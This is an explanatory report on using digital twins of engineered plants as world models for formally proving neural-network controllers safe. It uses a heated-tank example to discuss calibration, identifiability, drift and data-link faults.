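# Digital Twins of Engineered Facilities as World Models for Proving AI Controllers Safe

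## What is a digital twin, and what would a safety proof against one claim?

A digital twin is a computer model of one physical thing, such as a reactor, a factory line or a power grid. It takes in data from that thing's sensors and helps people or machines decide how to run it. Engineers use twins to predict wear, plan maintenance, test changes before making them and sometimes control equipment directly. The name dates from around 2010, when NASA staff were drawing up technology roadmaps, and much of the early work concerned airframes and aircraft engines. The practice is older than the name, as weather forecasters have long corrected their models with fresh observations and control engineers have combined a model with live measurements in a feedback loop.

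Suppose a company wants a neural network to set the valves and heaters in a plant, meaning the physical facility or process being modelled and controlled. The company can check this network, called the controller, on a digital twin before using it in the plant. Beyond trial runs, a mathematical proof can cover every situation that the twin's equations permit. But the proof only establishes safety in the twin, and the company needs the controller to be safe in the plant.

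### Models, shadows and twins

*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (National Academies, 2024) adapts its definition of a digital twin from aerospace, because several experts told the report's committee that the field had no agreed one. It defines a digital twin as a virtual counterpart that matches a system's structure, setting and behavior. The twin must also take in data from the system as it changes, make predictions that go beyond existing data, and inform decisions of some value. Information has to flow both ways, so that measurements from the plant update the twin and decisions based on the twin change the plant. The twin's effect on the plant can be fully automatic, as when a twin steers a wind farm in real time, or it can depend on a person who reads the twin's output and acts on it days later.

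Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature by how closely the computer model and the object are connected. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains the categories with cars. A CAD drawing of a car is a digital model, because no data passes automatically between the drawing and the car. The speed and mileage on a modern dashboard form a digital shadow, because data passes automatically only from the car to the display. A digital twin requires data to flow automatically in both directions.

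The two schemes disagree about the common case in which software recommends a setting and an operator types it in. The National Academies would call the software a twin, and the stricter scheme would call it a shadow. The looser test seems more useful for safety proofs, since people will usually decide whether to let a controller run at all. Whether live data reaches the model matters more. Kritzinger and Karner found little literature on full twins and more on models and shadows, and *An Expert Survey on Models and Digital Twins* (2025) interprets their review as showing that many systems sold as twins lacked automatic two-way data exchange. A system sold as a twin may therefore be a model that nobody has updated since the plant opened, and a proof against it would apply to the plant as designed.

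### A heated tank

A tank of liquid makes a convenient plant to think with. A heater puts in heat at a rate Q = 100 kW. A heat exchanger takes heat out, with cooling water at 40°C on its other side. The exchanger has a conductance, UA, of 5 kW/K, which means that it carries away 5 kW for every degree by which the tank is hotter than the water. The tank's temperature T then follows a heat balance:

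C dT/dt = Q − UA(T − 40)

Here C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the contents by one degree. The right-hand side is heat in minus heat out. The temperature stops changing when the two are equal, so 100 = 5(T − 40) and the tank settles at 60°C. Above 60°C the tank loses more heat than it gains and cools down, and below 60°C it warms up. The heat capacity affects only how fast this happens. The gap between T and 60°C shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval of length C/UA. The safety specification, a precise statement of what must not happen, is "T never exceeds 80°C".

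The balance written on paper is a digital model. It becomes a digital shadow when thermometer and flow readings continuously update its values of T and UA, and a digital twin when its output also helps control the heater and cooling valve.

A one-equation twin of a tank does not have to be a replica of it. In *The role of computational science in digital twins*, Willcox and Segundo summarise the National Academies study, which Willcox chaired, and stress that a twin should be fit for its purpose and that an exact copy is often neither necessary nor desirable. A twin that has to predict whether T passes 80°C can leave out the paint and the noise of the pump, but it must include anything that moves a significant amount of heat.

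### Checking the twin

Engineers divide the work of checking a simulation into verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, and the National Academies adopt standard definitions of all three. Verification means checking whether the code correctly solves the model's equations. For the tank, that includes checking that the program's numerical steps settle at 60°C. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real thing for its intended use, which for the tank requires comparing predictions with thermometer readings. Validation is needed even when verification succeeds, because the code may correctly solve the wrong equation. Uncertainty quantification means putting numbers on the errors in a prediction and accounting for every source of them. For the tank, the sources include noise in the thermometer, a poorly known UA and a missing term in the balance.

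Computer scientists also speak of verifying a twin when they mean proving something about its software. Huang, Topcu and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, prove that a drone and its twin stay properly synchronised even when messages between them arrive late or in the wrong order. Gunasekaran and Haverkort (2025), in *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical and Statistical Model Checking*, checked a running twin of a self-driving truck. The twin never deadlocked, but it failed most of the timing tests. The gap between control outputs could reach about 1.4 seconds, and they suspect that such delays are why the simulated truck hits an obstacle. These checks don't test the twin's physics, but they matter for a safety proof, because a proof that assumes fresh data is of little use if the data can be more than a second old. Practitioners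 mostly check the physics by comparing the twin's behaviour with the asset's, as 13 of 19 did in an interview study that Gunasekaran and Haverkort cite.

A comparison like that can go out of date. Plants wear, staff replace sensors, and the twin itself changes as new data comes in, so the National Academies concluded that validation and the related checks have to be continual. Willcox and Segundo wrote in 2024 that continual checking was "not yet computationally feasible" for applications that update in real time. That is surely too pessimistic for a tank modeled by one equation, but it is more plausible for a large plant with many coupled models. The National Academies also say that methods for judging a model's accuracy are mature for some single-discipline physics models, but much less so for coupled systems and for models learned from data.

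The committee also thought that the publicity about twins outweighed the "evidence base of success". Mark Girolami, chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute, had told it in 2022 that the evidence was "seriously lacking". In *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) mapped the abstracts of existing reviews and found that attention to trust was still uneven between fields. This only partly updates the committee's assessment, because what authors choose to discuss is a poor guide to how well working twins predict.

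### World model, specification, verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known plan for using such models to make AI safe. They argue that ordinary testing can miss serious faults, and they want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

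Formally, the controller is a policy π that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a distribution over next actions. A world model m takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the tank, that number could be the probability that T stays at or below 80°C for the next month. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

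The word "set" matters because a single distribution would force the modeller to assign odds to everything, including things whose odds nobody knows, such as how a careless contractor will treat the cooling valve. A set lets the modeller list what could happen and require the verifier to account for all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. A cautious model of the tank would give UA a range of values around 5 kW/K, and the proof would have to hold across that range.

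The framework ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much trust they deserve. The tank examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | World model | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions sit unstated in the training data | A controller trained on old logs and then installed |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next temperature from past readings |
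| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models they wrote themselves | A program that proposes many weighted heat balances and gives a decent weight to the one above |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The heat balance with a spread of values for UA, each term signed off by an engineer |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | The balance plus a proof that it leaves out no behaviour that the underlying physics permits |
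| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never requests more than 100 kW", a claim about its output alone |

By the wording of the levels, a well-audited physics-based twin belongs at level 3, and no twin can reach level 5, because that level does without a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which looks generous for a physics-based twin. Its equations may come from thermodynamics, but engineers fit its coefficients to data, and hardly anyone proves that the result is a sound abstraction of physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on starting conditions that people have to infer from observation. For example, no physical law gives the current value of UA in a particular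 heat exchanger.

A learned twin is at level 1 if it is a plain neural network trained on the plant's logs. It can reach level 2 if the learning produces a weighted collection of causal models that people can inspect, and higher if those models pass further checks. The National Academies consider a data-centred twin appropriate where data is abundant and decisions stay mostly within the conditions the data represents. They give the example of an aircraft engine twin trained on records from a whole fleet. Safety proofs are nearly the opposite case, because a competent operator keeps the tank well away from 80°C, so the logs contain the least data on the temperatures the specification concerns.

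Hybrid twins, which combine physical equations with learned components, are harder to assign to a level. The framework allows different levels for different parts of a system. But if a neural network adds a correction to the heat balance that directly affects T, the prediction of T is no more trustworthy than the network, which puts it at level 1. One solution would be to clip the correction to a fixed range and prove safety for every value in that range. The National Academies call hybrid modelling a productive path, but identify a particular gap in current methods for validating hybrids that contain black-box deep learning.

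### What the proof would claim

The tank is simple enough for a complete proof. Suppose the controller can set the heater anywhere from zero to 100 kW and cannot change the cooling. At exactly 80°C, the exchanger removes 5 × 40 = 200 kW. The heater adds at most 100 kW, so the tank loses at least 100 kW and its temperature falls. A tank that starts below 80°C can therefore never cross the limit. The proof holds for any neural network controller, however badly trained.

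The proof also depends on several assumptions about the plant: the heater cannot exceed 100 kW, the cooling water is no warmer than 40°C, no reaction in the liquid gives off heat, and the liquid mixes well enough to have a single temperature. It also assumes that UA is 5 kW/K, or at least no lower than 2.5 kW/K, the value at which the exchanger removes exactly 100 kW at 80°C. If deposits in the exchanger reduce UA below 2.5 kW/K while the heater is at full power, the tank can exceed its limit even though every line of the proof is correct.

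So the claim is always that the specification holds if the plant behaves as the model allows. A bigger model or a more capable verifier changes what the model allows and which controllers pass, but the claim still depends on that condition.

Dalrymple and colleagues know this, and they answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They say a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly, and they give a simple formula for how small chances of model error add up over time. They also argue that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The second argument is correct but limited. Once the assumption "UA is at least 2.5" is written down, the plant's staff know what to measure, but the assumption may still be false. For the same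 reason, they suggest watching for signs that the model has stopped fitting while the AI is running, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers laboratories where AI plans and runs the experiments, says the basic challenge is to make a digital twin accurate enough that safe behaviour in simulation guarantees safe behaviour in reality, and fast enough to check actions in real time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

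A world model may describe regularities common to many machines, but a digital twin represents one particular machine. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore adds synchronisation, identity, version consistency and domain validity to the things that must be protected when a twin serves as the world model. For the tank, the twin's temperature must be current, and its data must come from this tank and not the one next to it. The version that the verifier analysed must also be the version now in use, which is hard to ensure because a twin is meant to keep updating. Finally, the tank must stay within the conditions for which somebody validated the equations. These requirements are among the proof's assumptions, and most of the open questions about proving controllers safe on twins are about whether engineers can establish those assumptions for a real plant and keep them true.

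## How is a twin fitted to sensor data?

The safety proof for the tank holds only if UA is at least 2.5 kW/K. No instrument reads UA directly, so engineers infer it from temperatures, flows and heater power through calibration, which means choosing the twin's parameters so that its outputs match the measurements. They clean the data before calibrating. Once the twin is running, software keeps updating the estimate of the plant's current state.

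### Cleaning and reconciling the measurements

Raw logs contain gaps, readings from failed sensors and readings from days when the plant was off. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, built a twin of the water cooling at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, from readings at ten-minute intervals through 2023. They removed records affected by sensor faults or maintenance shutdowns, and physically impossible ones, such as those showing water leaving the computer colder than it entered, which left 47,186 of 49,869 records. This cleaning is sensible for a twin of normal operation, but it can discard some of the most informative data, because a shutdown is one of the few times when a plant moves far from its usual state.

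The sensors that survive cleaning still disagree with each other. When the tank is steady, the heat going in must equal the heat coming out. Suppose the power meter reads 99.5 kW, with a standard error of 1 kW. The flow and temperature rise of the cooling water imply that 104.5 kW is leaving, with a standard error of 3 kW. Data reconciliation finds the corrections that make the measurements obey the balance while keeping this sum as small as possible:

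Σ (correction / standard error)²

The answer here is 100 kW. The meter reading moves by 0.5 kW and the less accurate cooling-water figure by 4.5 kW, so the sum is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. Random errors alone would push the sum above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so 2.5 is no cause for concern. If the cooling-water figure were 114.5 kW, the sum would be 22.5, and somebody should check whether a flow meter is faulty or the balance itself is wrong, for example because a reaction in the liquid gives off heat.

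Mass balances work the same way. Joo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins*, modelled an industrial air-drying system at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, of the kind that battery factories use. They determined its airflows by requiring the flow in to equal the flow out. The 232 m³/h of outdoor air and 189 m³/h of returning air total 421 m³/h, of which 250 goes to the dry chamber and 171 to a branch that regenerates the drying wheel.

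Reconciliation requires redundancy, meaning at least two ways to determine the same quantity. Engineers usually average the readings over time first, which reduces noise but also smooths out fast changes.

### Estimating the parameters

The standard method is least squares. The engineer picks the parameters that minimize the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between the twin's prediction and a sensor reading. The tank's steady temperature is 40 + Q/UA, so readings scattered around 60°C at 100 kW give UA = 5 kW/K. A thermometer that reads half a degree high would shift this estimate by about 2.5%.

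Readings at a second heater setting test the equation as well as the parameter. At 50 kW the tank should settle at 50°C. If it settles at 48°C, no single value of UA fits both settings and something is missing from the heat balance.

Bigger twins are fitted in the same way, but with more searching. *A Digital Twin of Evaporative Thermo-Fluidic Process in Fixation Unit* (2025) fits two coefficients in a twin of an inkjet printer's dryer by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair with the smallest root-mean-square error. It uses a separate set of measurements for validation. *An Intelligent IoT-Based Predictive Control System for Water Quality and Energy Management* uses least squares to fit the rates of oxygen transfer, respiration and nitrification in a fish pond over an initial baseline period.

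### Tracking the state and what nobody measures

Parameters change slowly, but the temperature changes all the time, and each thermometer reading is noisy. A Kalman filter combines the model's prediction with the latest reading, weighting each by its accuracy. For one variable it alternates between two steps. It first predicts the temperature a short time Δt ahead:

T⁻ = T + (Δt/C)(Q − UA(T − 40))

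P⁻ = a²P + q, where a = 1 − UA·Δt/C

It then updates the prediction with the reading z:

K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r)

T = T⁻ + K(z − T⁻)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

P is the variance of the temperature estimate, q is the variance that unmodelled influences add at each step, and r is the variance of the thermometer's noise. The minus sign marks values calculated before the reading arrives. Suppose the filter predicts 60°C with a variance of 0.2, and the thermometer, whose noise has a variance of 0.8, reads 61°C. Then K is 0.2, the new estimate is 60.2°C, and its variance falls to 0.16. A less noisy thermometer would raise K and bring the estimate closer to the reading.

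Twins of real plants need many variables. *A digital twin and deep-learning ensemble for cyber attack detection* describes a twin that predicts 51 quantities in a six-stage water-treatment plant, including tank levels, flows and valve positions. Correcting a running model with incoming data is called data assimilation. The National Academies consider it central to twins but conclude that it "alone lacks the learning ability needed for a digital twin". The filter above, for example, corrects T but does not change the heat balance. An engineer can add UA to the tracked variables so that its estimate changes as deposits build up in the exchanger, but this does not supply a term missing from the heat balance.

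Some quantities have no sensor. A soft sensor calculates an estimate of such a quantity from measured ones. For instance, dividing the heat that the cooling water carries off by the temperature difference across the exchanger gives a running estimate of UA. These estimates are hard to check. The printer in the dryer study has no real-time moisture sensor, so its developers could only compare temperatures, and a twin with the right temperature can still have the wrong moisture.

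Some logs also contain soft-sensor values that aren't labeled as such. Jadhav and Liu found that software had calculated the heat-load columns in Frontier's data from the flow and the water temperatures, using the same constant for the coolant's specific heat in every record. Anyone who used the heat load and that constant to predict the temperatures would get a perfect fit but learn nothing from it, because they would only be reversing the software's calculation.

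### When the equations are wrong

Least squares assumes that the model would be right if only its parameters were. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dropped that assumption and wrote:

measurement = model(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for known conditions such as the heater power, and θ for unknown parameters such as UA. The discrepancy is the error that remains even with the best parameters, because the equations are incomplete. In this Bayesian method, the engineer starts with a probability distribution for everything unknown (the prior) and uses the data to update it (the posterior). The discrepancy has no known formula, so the engineer represents it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. Predictions then include uncertainty about the model as well as its parameters.

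Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, examined how much a discrepancy term helps, using a made-up machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = θx. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), so the true θ, its efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, reports that fitting θ without the discrepancy term to 91 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6 gave 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007. That estimate is about 17 standard deviations below the true value. Unlimited data from the same range would remove the uncertainty but still give the wrong estimate, 0.529.

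O'Hagan's other example is closer to a safety question because it concerns a maximum temperature, which a proof about a temperature limit needs. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and its true peak temperature is 12.17. A slightly wrong model, fitted to 91 readings from before and after the peak, estimated the maximum at 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Fitted only to the early rise, the same model estimated 19.42. So a slightly wrong model can either underestimate or overestimate the maximum.

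Including the discrepancy makes predictions accurate within the range of the data, and they improve with more data. But in the machine example, the estimate of θ became much less precise and still missed the truth, and predictions far outside the data remained poor. This happens because, for any value of θ, some discrepancy curve exactly makes up the difference between model and reality, so the data cannot separate the effect of θ from that of the discrepancy. The tank has the same ambiguity. A steady 60°C fits UA = 5 with no other heat loss and UA = 4.5 with 10 kW escaping through the walls equally well.

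Only outside knowledge can separate θ from the discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true θ only with a realistic prior for the discrepancy, and O'Hagan's version required its curve to start flat at zero and then fall. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), which revisits the machine, also finds that an informative prior works well, but notes that such conditions on the curve's slope are hard to obtain. An engineer can supply them only by knowing what the model is missing, which here is friction. The case where the engineer doesn't know is more worrying for a safety proof.

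Similar systems can share some of this knowledge. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) estimates two physical parameters for each of several people. Ignoring the discrepancy between the model and the real system made both estimates systematically too low. Including it gave ranges that covered every true value, but one person's range was almost as wide as the prior, so the data had added very little. Pooling information about the discrepancy across people cut the uncertainty by about a third for one parameter and nearly half for the other. A company with ten identical tanks could try pooling their data in the same way.

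*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals after calibration vary smoothly with conditions. Checking for this pattern requires data from different conditions. For many twins, developers don't try to identify every parameter precisely. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* describes a waste-treatment twin whose developers matched plant-wide outputs such as biogas yield and did not try to identify each reaction rate. This approach is reasonable for predicting ordinary operation but risky when a proof has to cover conditions outside the data, because parameters that compensate for each other's errors in one regime may not do so in another.

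### What steady readings leave out

A parameter can stay unknown even when the equations are exactly right. In the tank's heat balance, C multiplies the rate of change of temperature. At a steady 60°C that rate is zero, so C drops out and every value fits equally well. C is then said to be not identifiable from the data. A year of steady readings will determine UA very precisely but leave C unknown. Least squares cannot determine C from these readings, and Bayesian calibration just returns the engineer's prior for it.

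A Kalman filter won't reveal the problem either, because it predicts 60°C whatever the value of C. Small disturbances carry a little information about C in principle, but ordinary thermometer noise would hide it. An extra kilowatt for one minute would warm the tank by about 0.03°C if C is 2,000 kJ/K and 0.05°C if C is 1,000 kJ/K.

The proof in the previous section didn't use C because it assumed that the cooling works. C matters once the proof has to cover a cooling failure. With no heat leaving, the temperature rises at Q/C, so the tank takes 20C/Q to climb from 60°C to 80°C. That is 400 seconds if C is 2,000 kJ/K and 200 seconds if C is 1,000 kJ/K. A twin with the first value would match every steady reading from a real tank with the second, but it would overestimate the time to reach 80°C by a factor of two. If a backup controller cuts the heater 300 seconds after the cooling stops, the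 twin's tank peaks at 75°C and the design passes, but the real tank would reach 90°C.

For a plain tank of water, an engineer can calculate C as mass times specific heat, which is better than any curve fit. A value of 2,000 kJ/K corresponds to about 480 kg of water, and a level gauge would reveal a half-empty tank. The calculation works less well when much of the heat goes into metal, insulation or an uncertain mixture. Even Frontier's coolant was uncertain, because the data lists it as half glycol and half water but does not specify whether by mass or volume. Jadhav and Liu had three candidates for its specific heat, 3,190, 3,500 and 3,709 J/(kg·K), which differ by up to 16%.

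The Korean dry-air twin also had an identifiability problem. Joo and colleagues found that data from ordinary operating points determined only one combination of its parameters, so different sets of values would have matched the data equally well. They got the missing information from the humidity at which the recirculating air settled when the system was extremely dry.

### Experiments that would settle it

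To learn C, someone has to change the tank's temperature. They could cut the heater from 100 kW to 80 kW and watch the tank cool towards 56°C. After 200 seconds it would be at about 58.4°C if C is 2,000 kJ/K and 57.5°C if C is 1,000 kJ/K, a difference that a decent thermometer can detect. They could instead stop the cooling water for 30 seconds, which would raise the tank to 61.5°C if C is 2,000 kJ/K and 63°C if C is 1,000 kJ/K. Lowering the heater power is the better first test because it moves the tank away from its limit, although stopping the cooling imitates the accident more closely.

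Researchers with a test building or rig are free to operate it in ways that help them fit the twin. *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (2026) left the thermal management switched off so that temperatures could change on their own, then calibrated the twin on the first 60% of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. *An efficient Bayesian experimental calibration of dynamic thermal models* (2019) reports a special heating sequence for finding a building's thermal resistance and capacity, unlike the heating in the building's normal use.

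Operators of working plants have good reasons to refuse experiments that disturb the process. A temperature swing can spoil a batch, and a sudden change can trip protective equipment. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) states that gathering informative data worsens control performance while the experiment lasts. In *Improvement of Identification Procedure Using Hybrid Cuckoo Search Algorithm* (2019), engineers needed to identify the turbine and excitation models of the Chabahar gas power plant while it was feeding the grid. They ruled out the textbook choice, a signal that jumps up and down at irregular intervals, because of concerns about system protection. Instead, they stepped the power setting by almost 5 MW in a regular square wave.

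Old records can sometimes replace a new test if they capture events that change the temperature, such as a cold start, an emergency stop or a pump failure. These events are hard to find because, as *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) notes, continuous plants are designed to run at steady state. It advises removing long steady stretches before fitting a dynamic model. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) also warns that one very large record "swamps the informative data with the under-informative". It combines records from a gas turbine archive, none informative enough alone, into a set from which a model can be calculated.

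Even a good experiment can give wrong parameter values if the model's equations are too simple. *Evaluation of the reliability of building energy performance models for parameter estimation* (2019) compares two models for estimating the heat capacity of wall materials. The detailed model, which calculates how heat moves through the wall, recovered the capacity accurately. The simplified one, which lumps the wall into a few temperatures, was off by almost 50% for one material. The tank's heat balance is also a lumped model, with one temperature for both the liquid and the steel vessel. If the steel warms more slowly than the liquid, short and long tests will give different values of C.

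### How closely real twins fit

Papers on recent twins of real equipment report small errors. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) models the cooling of a working data centre, and *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a twin of a test facility for small nuclear reactors.

| Twin | Reported error | What the figure covers |
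|---|---|---|
| Frontier's cooling loop (Jadhav and Liu) | 0.55–0.91°C, or 1.96–2.67% | Return water temperatures over a year |
| Data-centre cooling (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.50–2.89% | Temperatures, cooling load and power, after calibration on historical data |
| Dry-air system (Joo and colleagues) | Within 0.1°C; heater power within 5% | A mode of operation and a power reading left out of the fit |
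| Reactor test facility (*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*) | 3.15 K on average | Steady temperatures |

Percentage errors for temperature mean little, because they depend on where the scale puts zero. Frontier's 2.67% would be about 0.3% in kelvin. The usual accuracy limit is also lenient. ASHRAE Guideline 14, which a society of heating and cooling engineers wrote for measuring energy savings, accepts errors of up to 30% on hourly data. For Frontier's return water, that would allow an error of about 10°C. Jadhav and Liu set themselves a limit of 5%.

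Their result is weaker than it looks. They avoided the circular fit by using a specific heat of 3,500 instead of the log's 3,709, and they call the resulting error a genuine test. But a 6% change in specific heat shifts a temperature rise of 13.8°C by about 0.8°C, which is nearly all of the largest error in the table, so that error comes mostly from the difference between the two specific heats. They acknowledge that the twin still needs testing while loads are changing.

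The data-centre figures measure how well the twin matches the sensor data after calibration, and Zhang and colleagues note that data from routine control covers few conditions. The evidence is strongest for the dry-air twin. Joo and colleagues fitted it to three humidity readings with the drying wheel in use, then used it to predict what happens when air bypasses the wheel. The wheel is inactive in that mode, so the test mainly checks the rest of the system. But the twin also predicted the heater's power and the measured responses to sudden changes in input.

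The reactor twin consistently predicted temperatures 2–4 K too low. This reduces the safety margin for an upper temperature limit, because the facility is hotter than the twin predicts, although the twin's developers describe the error as a "slight conservative bias" that adds to safety margins. A proof on such a twin would have to lower the limit by at least 4 K to compensate.

### Checking a learned twin against contracts

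Twins made from neural networks have no UA or C to inspect. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) observes that a model built purely from data will most likely lack features of the system that don't appear in the data. A network trained on steady tank readings might keep predicting 60°C after the cooling fails.

Naeem and Seceleanu (2025), in *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, looked for errors of this kind in a neural-network twin of a wood-fired boiler. They wrote 14 contracts, each pairing an assumption with a guarantee. Under one contract, while the burner is below the boiling point, the boiler's temperature must not fall when the burner's rises, or rise when the burner's falls. Their software ran the twin on chosen inputs, smoothed the inputs and predictions with a moving average, and passed both to UPPAAL, a program that checks whether a model with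 clocks can ever break a stated rule.

They report three broken contracts. The predicted boiler temperature did not change as the burner cooled, which they attribute to the network learning heat transfer poorly. The twin also requested wood when there was plenty and gave a false low-water alarm that shut down the burner. An average error over the whole dataset could easily hide faults like these.

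The method finds faults but doesn't prove their absence, because UPPAAL only checks predictions from the runs someone chose to simulate. The boiler was a model with randomly assigned rates, so the study doesn't measure accuracy on a physical plant. The contracts can also be wrong. A real boiler keeps warming as long as the burner is hotter, even while the burner cools, so Naeem and Seceleanu have to allow for a delay between the two temperatures.

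Contracts that specify only the direction of a change also can't replace a measurement of C. A network that always predicts 60°C would violate the contract "if the cooling stops while the heater is on, the temperature rises", but the twin that allows 400 seconds and the twin that allows 200 would both satisfy it.

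## How does a twin drift from its plant, and how is drift detected?

Calibration fits a twin to the plant as it was when the data were collected. As the plant changes, the mismatch between the two grows, which engineers call drift. Drift can make a safety proof's assumptions false even if the controller hasn't changed.

### Where drift comes from

As a plant ages, deposits build up in heat exchangers (fouling), moving parts wear and catalysts lose activity. Sensors drift too, so a thermometer that was accurate when new may read a few degrees off years later. Staff sometimes replace parts or change settings without recording it. The data link between plant and twin can also delay, lose or corrupt messages, which gives the twin wrong information even if the plant and its sensors are fine.

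Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, report how often drift forces an update in working factories. Their company, Liveline Technologies, has run neural-network twins of polymer production lines for the car industry since 2023. Its software retrains models an average of 3.2 times per product per quarter. Worsening performance triggers 32% of these retrainings, or about one per product per quarter, and equipment or process changes trigger the other 68%, or about one every six weeks.

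These figures come from the company itself and count decisions to retrain rather than measure wear, but they suggest that a twin can need updating more often because people changed something than because the plant aged. The two causes also interact. Gu and colleagues note that dies and heaters wear gradually and then change abruptly at maintenance, so a twin that has tracked the wear is wrong again as soon as someone replaces a part.

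### Different faults with the same residual

Suppose fouling cuts the tank's UA from 5 to 4 kW/K. At 100 kW the tank settles at 40 + 100/4 = 65°C, but the twin still uses the old UA and predicts 60°C, so the residual is 5 K. A clean tank whose thermometer reads 5 K too high gives the same residual, although the tank is no closer to its limit.

Fouling combined with a thermometer that reads 5 K too low is worse. The tank is at 65°C, the thermometer shows 60°C and the twin predicts 60°C. The residual is zero, yet the margin below 80°C has shrunk from 20 K to 15 K.

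| Condition | True temperature | Main thermometer | Second thermometer | Residual on main thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean exchanger, good sensor | 60°C | 60°C | 60°C | 0 |
| Fouled exchanger, good sensor | 65°C | 65°C | 65°C | 5 K |
| Clean exchanger, sensor 5 K high | 60°C | 65°C | 60°C | 5 K |
| Fouled exchanger, sensor 5 K low | 65°C | 60°C | 65°C | 0 |

A safety design may rely on the lost quarter. With C at 2,000 kJ/K, the tank warms by 15 K in the 300 seconds between the loss of cooling and the backup controller cutting the heater. A tank that starts at 65°C therefore reaches 80°C and has no margin left.

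A second thermometer distinguishes all four conditions, as the table shows. It should be of a different type, because two identical thermometers may drift in the same direction. A flow meter and thermometers on the cooling water would not help here, because they measure the heat leaving the tank, which at a steady temperature is 100 kW whether the exchanger is clean or fouled.

If there is only one thermometer, a small experiment can still distinguish fouling from a constant sensor error. Cutting the heater from 100 to 80 kW cools a clean tank by 4 K and a fouled one by 5 K. The sensor error is the same before and after the cut, so it doesn't affect the measured drop. In the case with no residual, the thermometer reading would fall from 60°C to 55°C, while the twin would predict 56°C.

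Feedback control can also hide fouling. A controller that holds the tank at 60°C responds to fouling by lowering the heater power to 80 kW, so the temperature log looks normal. The fouling shows up only if the twin receives the true heater power, because the twin then predicts 56°C while the tank stays at 60°C.

### Faults in the data link

The heater's actual power can differ from the commanded power. Suppose the controller sends a command to cut power to 80 kW and the link confirms it, but the heater stays at 100 kW and the tank remains at 60°C. An engineer who trusts the confirmation would calculate UA = 80/20 = 4 kW/K and wrongly conclude that the exchanger had fouled.

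*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) reports faults of this kind, found while building a twin of a mobile network with components from several vendors. In one release of open-source 5G software, every routine for handling control commands reported success without passing the command on to the scheduler, the component that shares out radio capacity. In another case, the same acknowledgement had different meanings in two versions of a protocol, so a command took effect while its sender received a refusal. The paper lists seven such incompatibilities, five of which can't appear when one vendor supplies everything. Its solution was to ignore the acknowledgement and check what the scheduler did. For the tank, that means putting a power meter on the heater.

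Errors caused by late messages are harder to find by testing, because they may occur only when messages are processed in a rare order. *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control* (Huang, Varshney and Willcox) gives the example of three sensor readings that reach a drone's twin together but date from times 1, 3 and 2. If the twin treats the last reading it processes as the newest, it replaces the time-3 reading with the older one from time 2.

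Temporal logic can rule out such errors in a model of the link. It is a notation for statements about what must always, or eventually, be true as a system changes. For their proof, Huang and colleagues model the drone, the twin and the message channels as one machine with a finite number of states. They round continuous quantities to whole numbers and let messages leave a queue out of order, up to a maximum delay. A program called a model checker then checks every state the machine can reach. With two sensors, it checked about 12.6 million states in 15 hours. Adding a third sensor raised the time to 48 hours.

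One of their rules is that every command the drone executes must be newer than the one before. The checker found a sequence that broke this rule. The drone carried out a default manoeuvre because it had received no command, and then accepted a command whose timestamp was no newer. Huang and colleagues had left out a timestamp check, so they added one.

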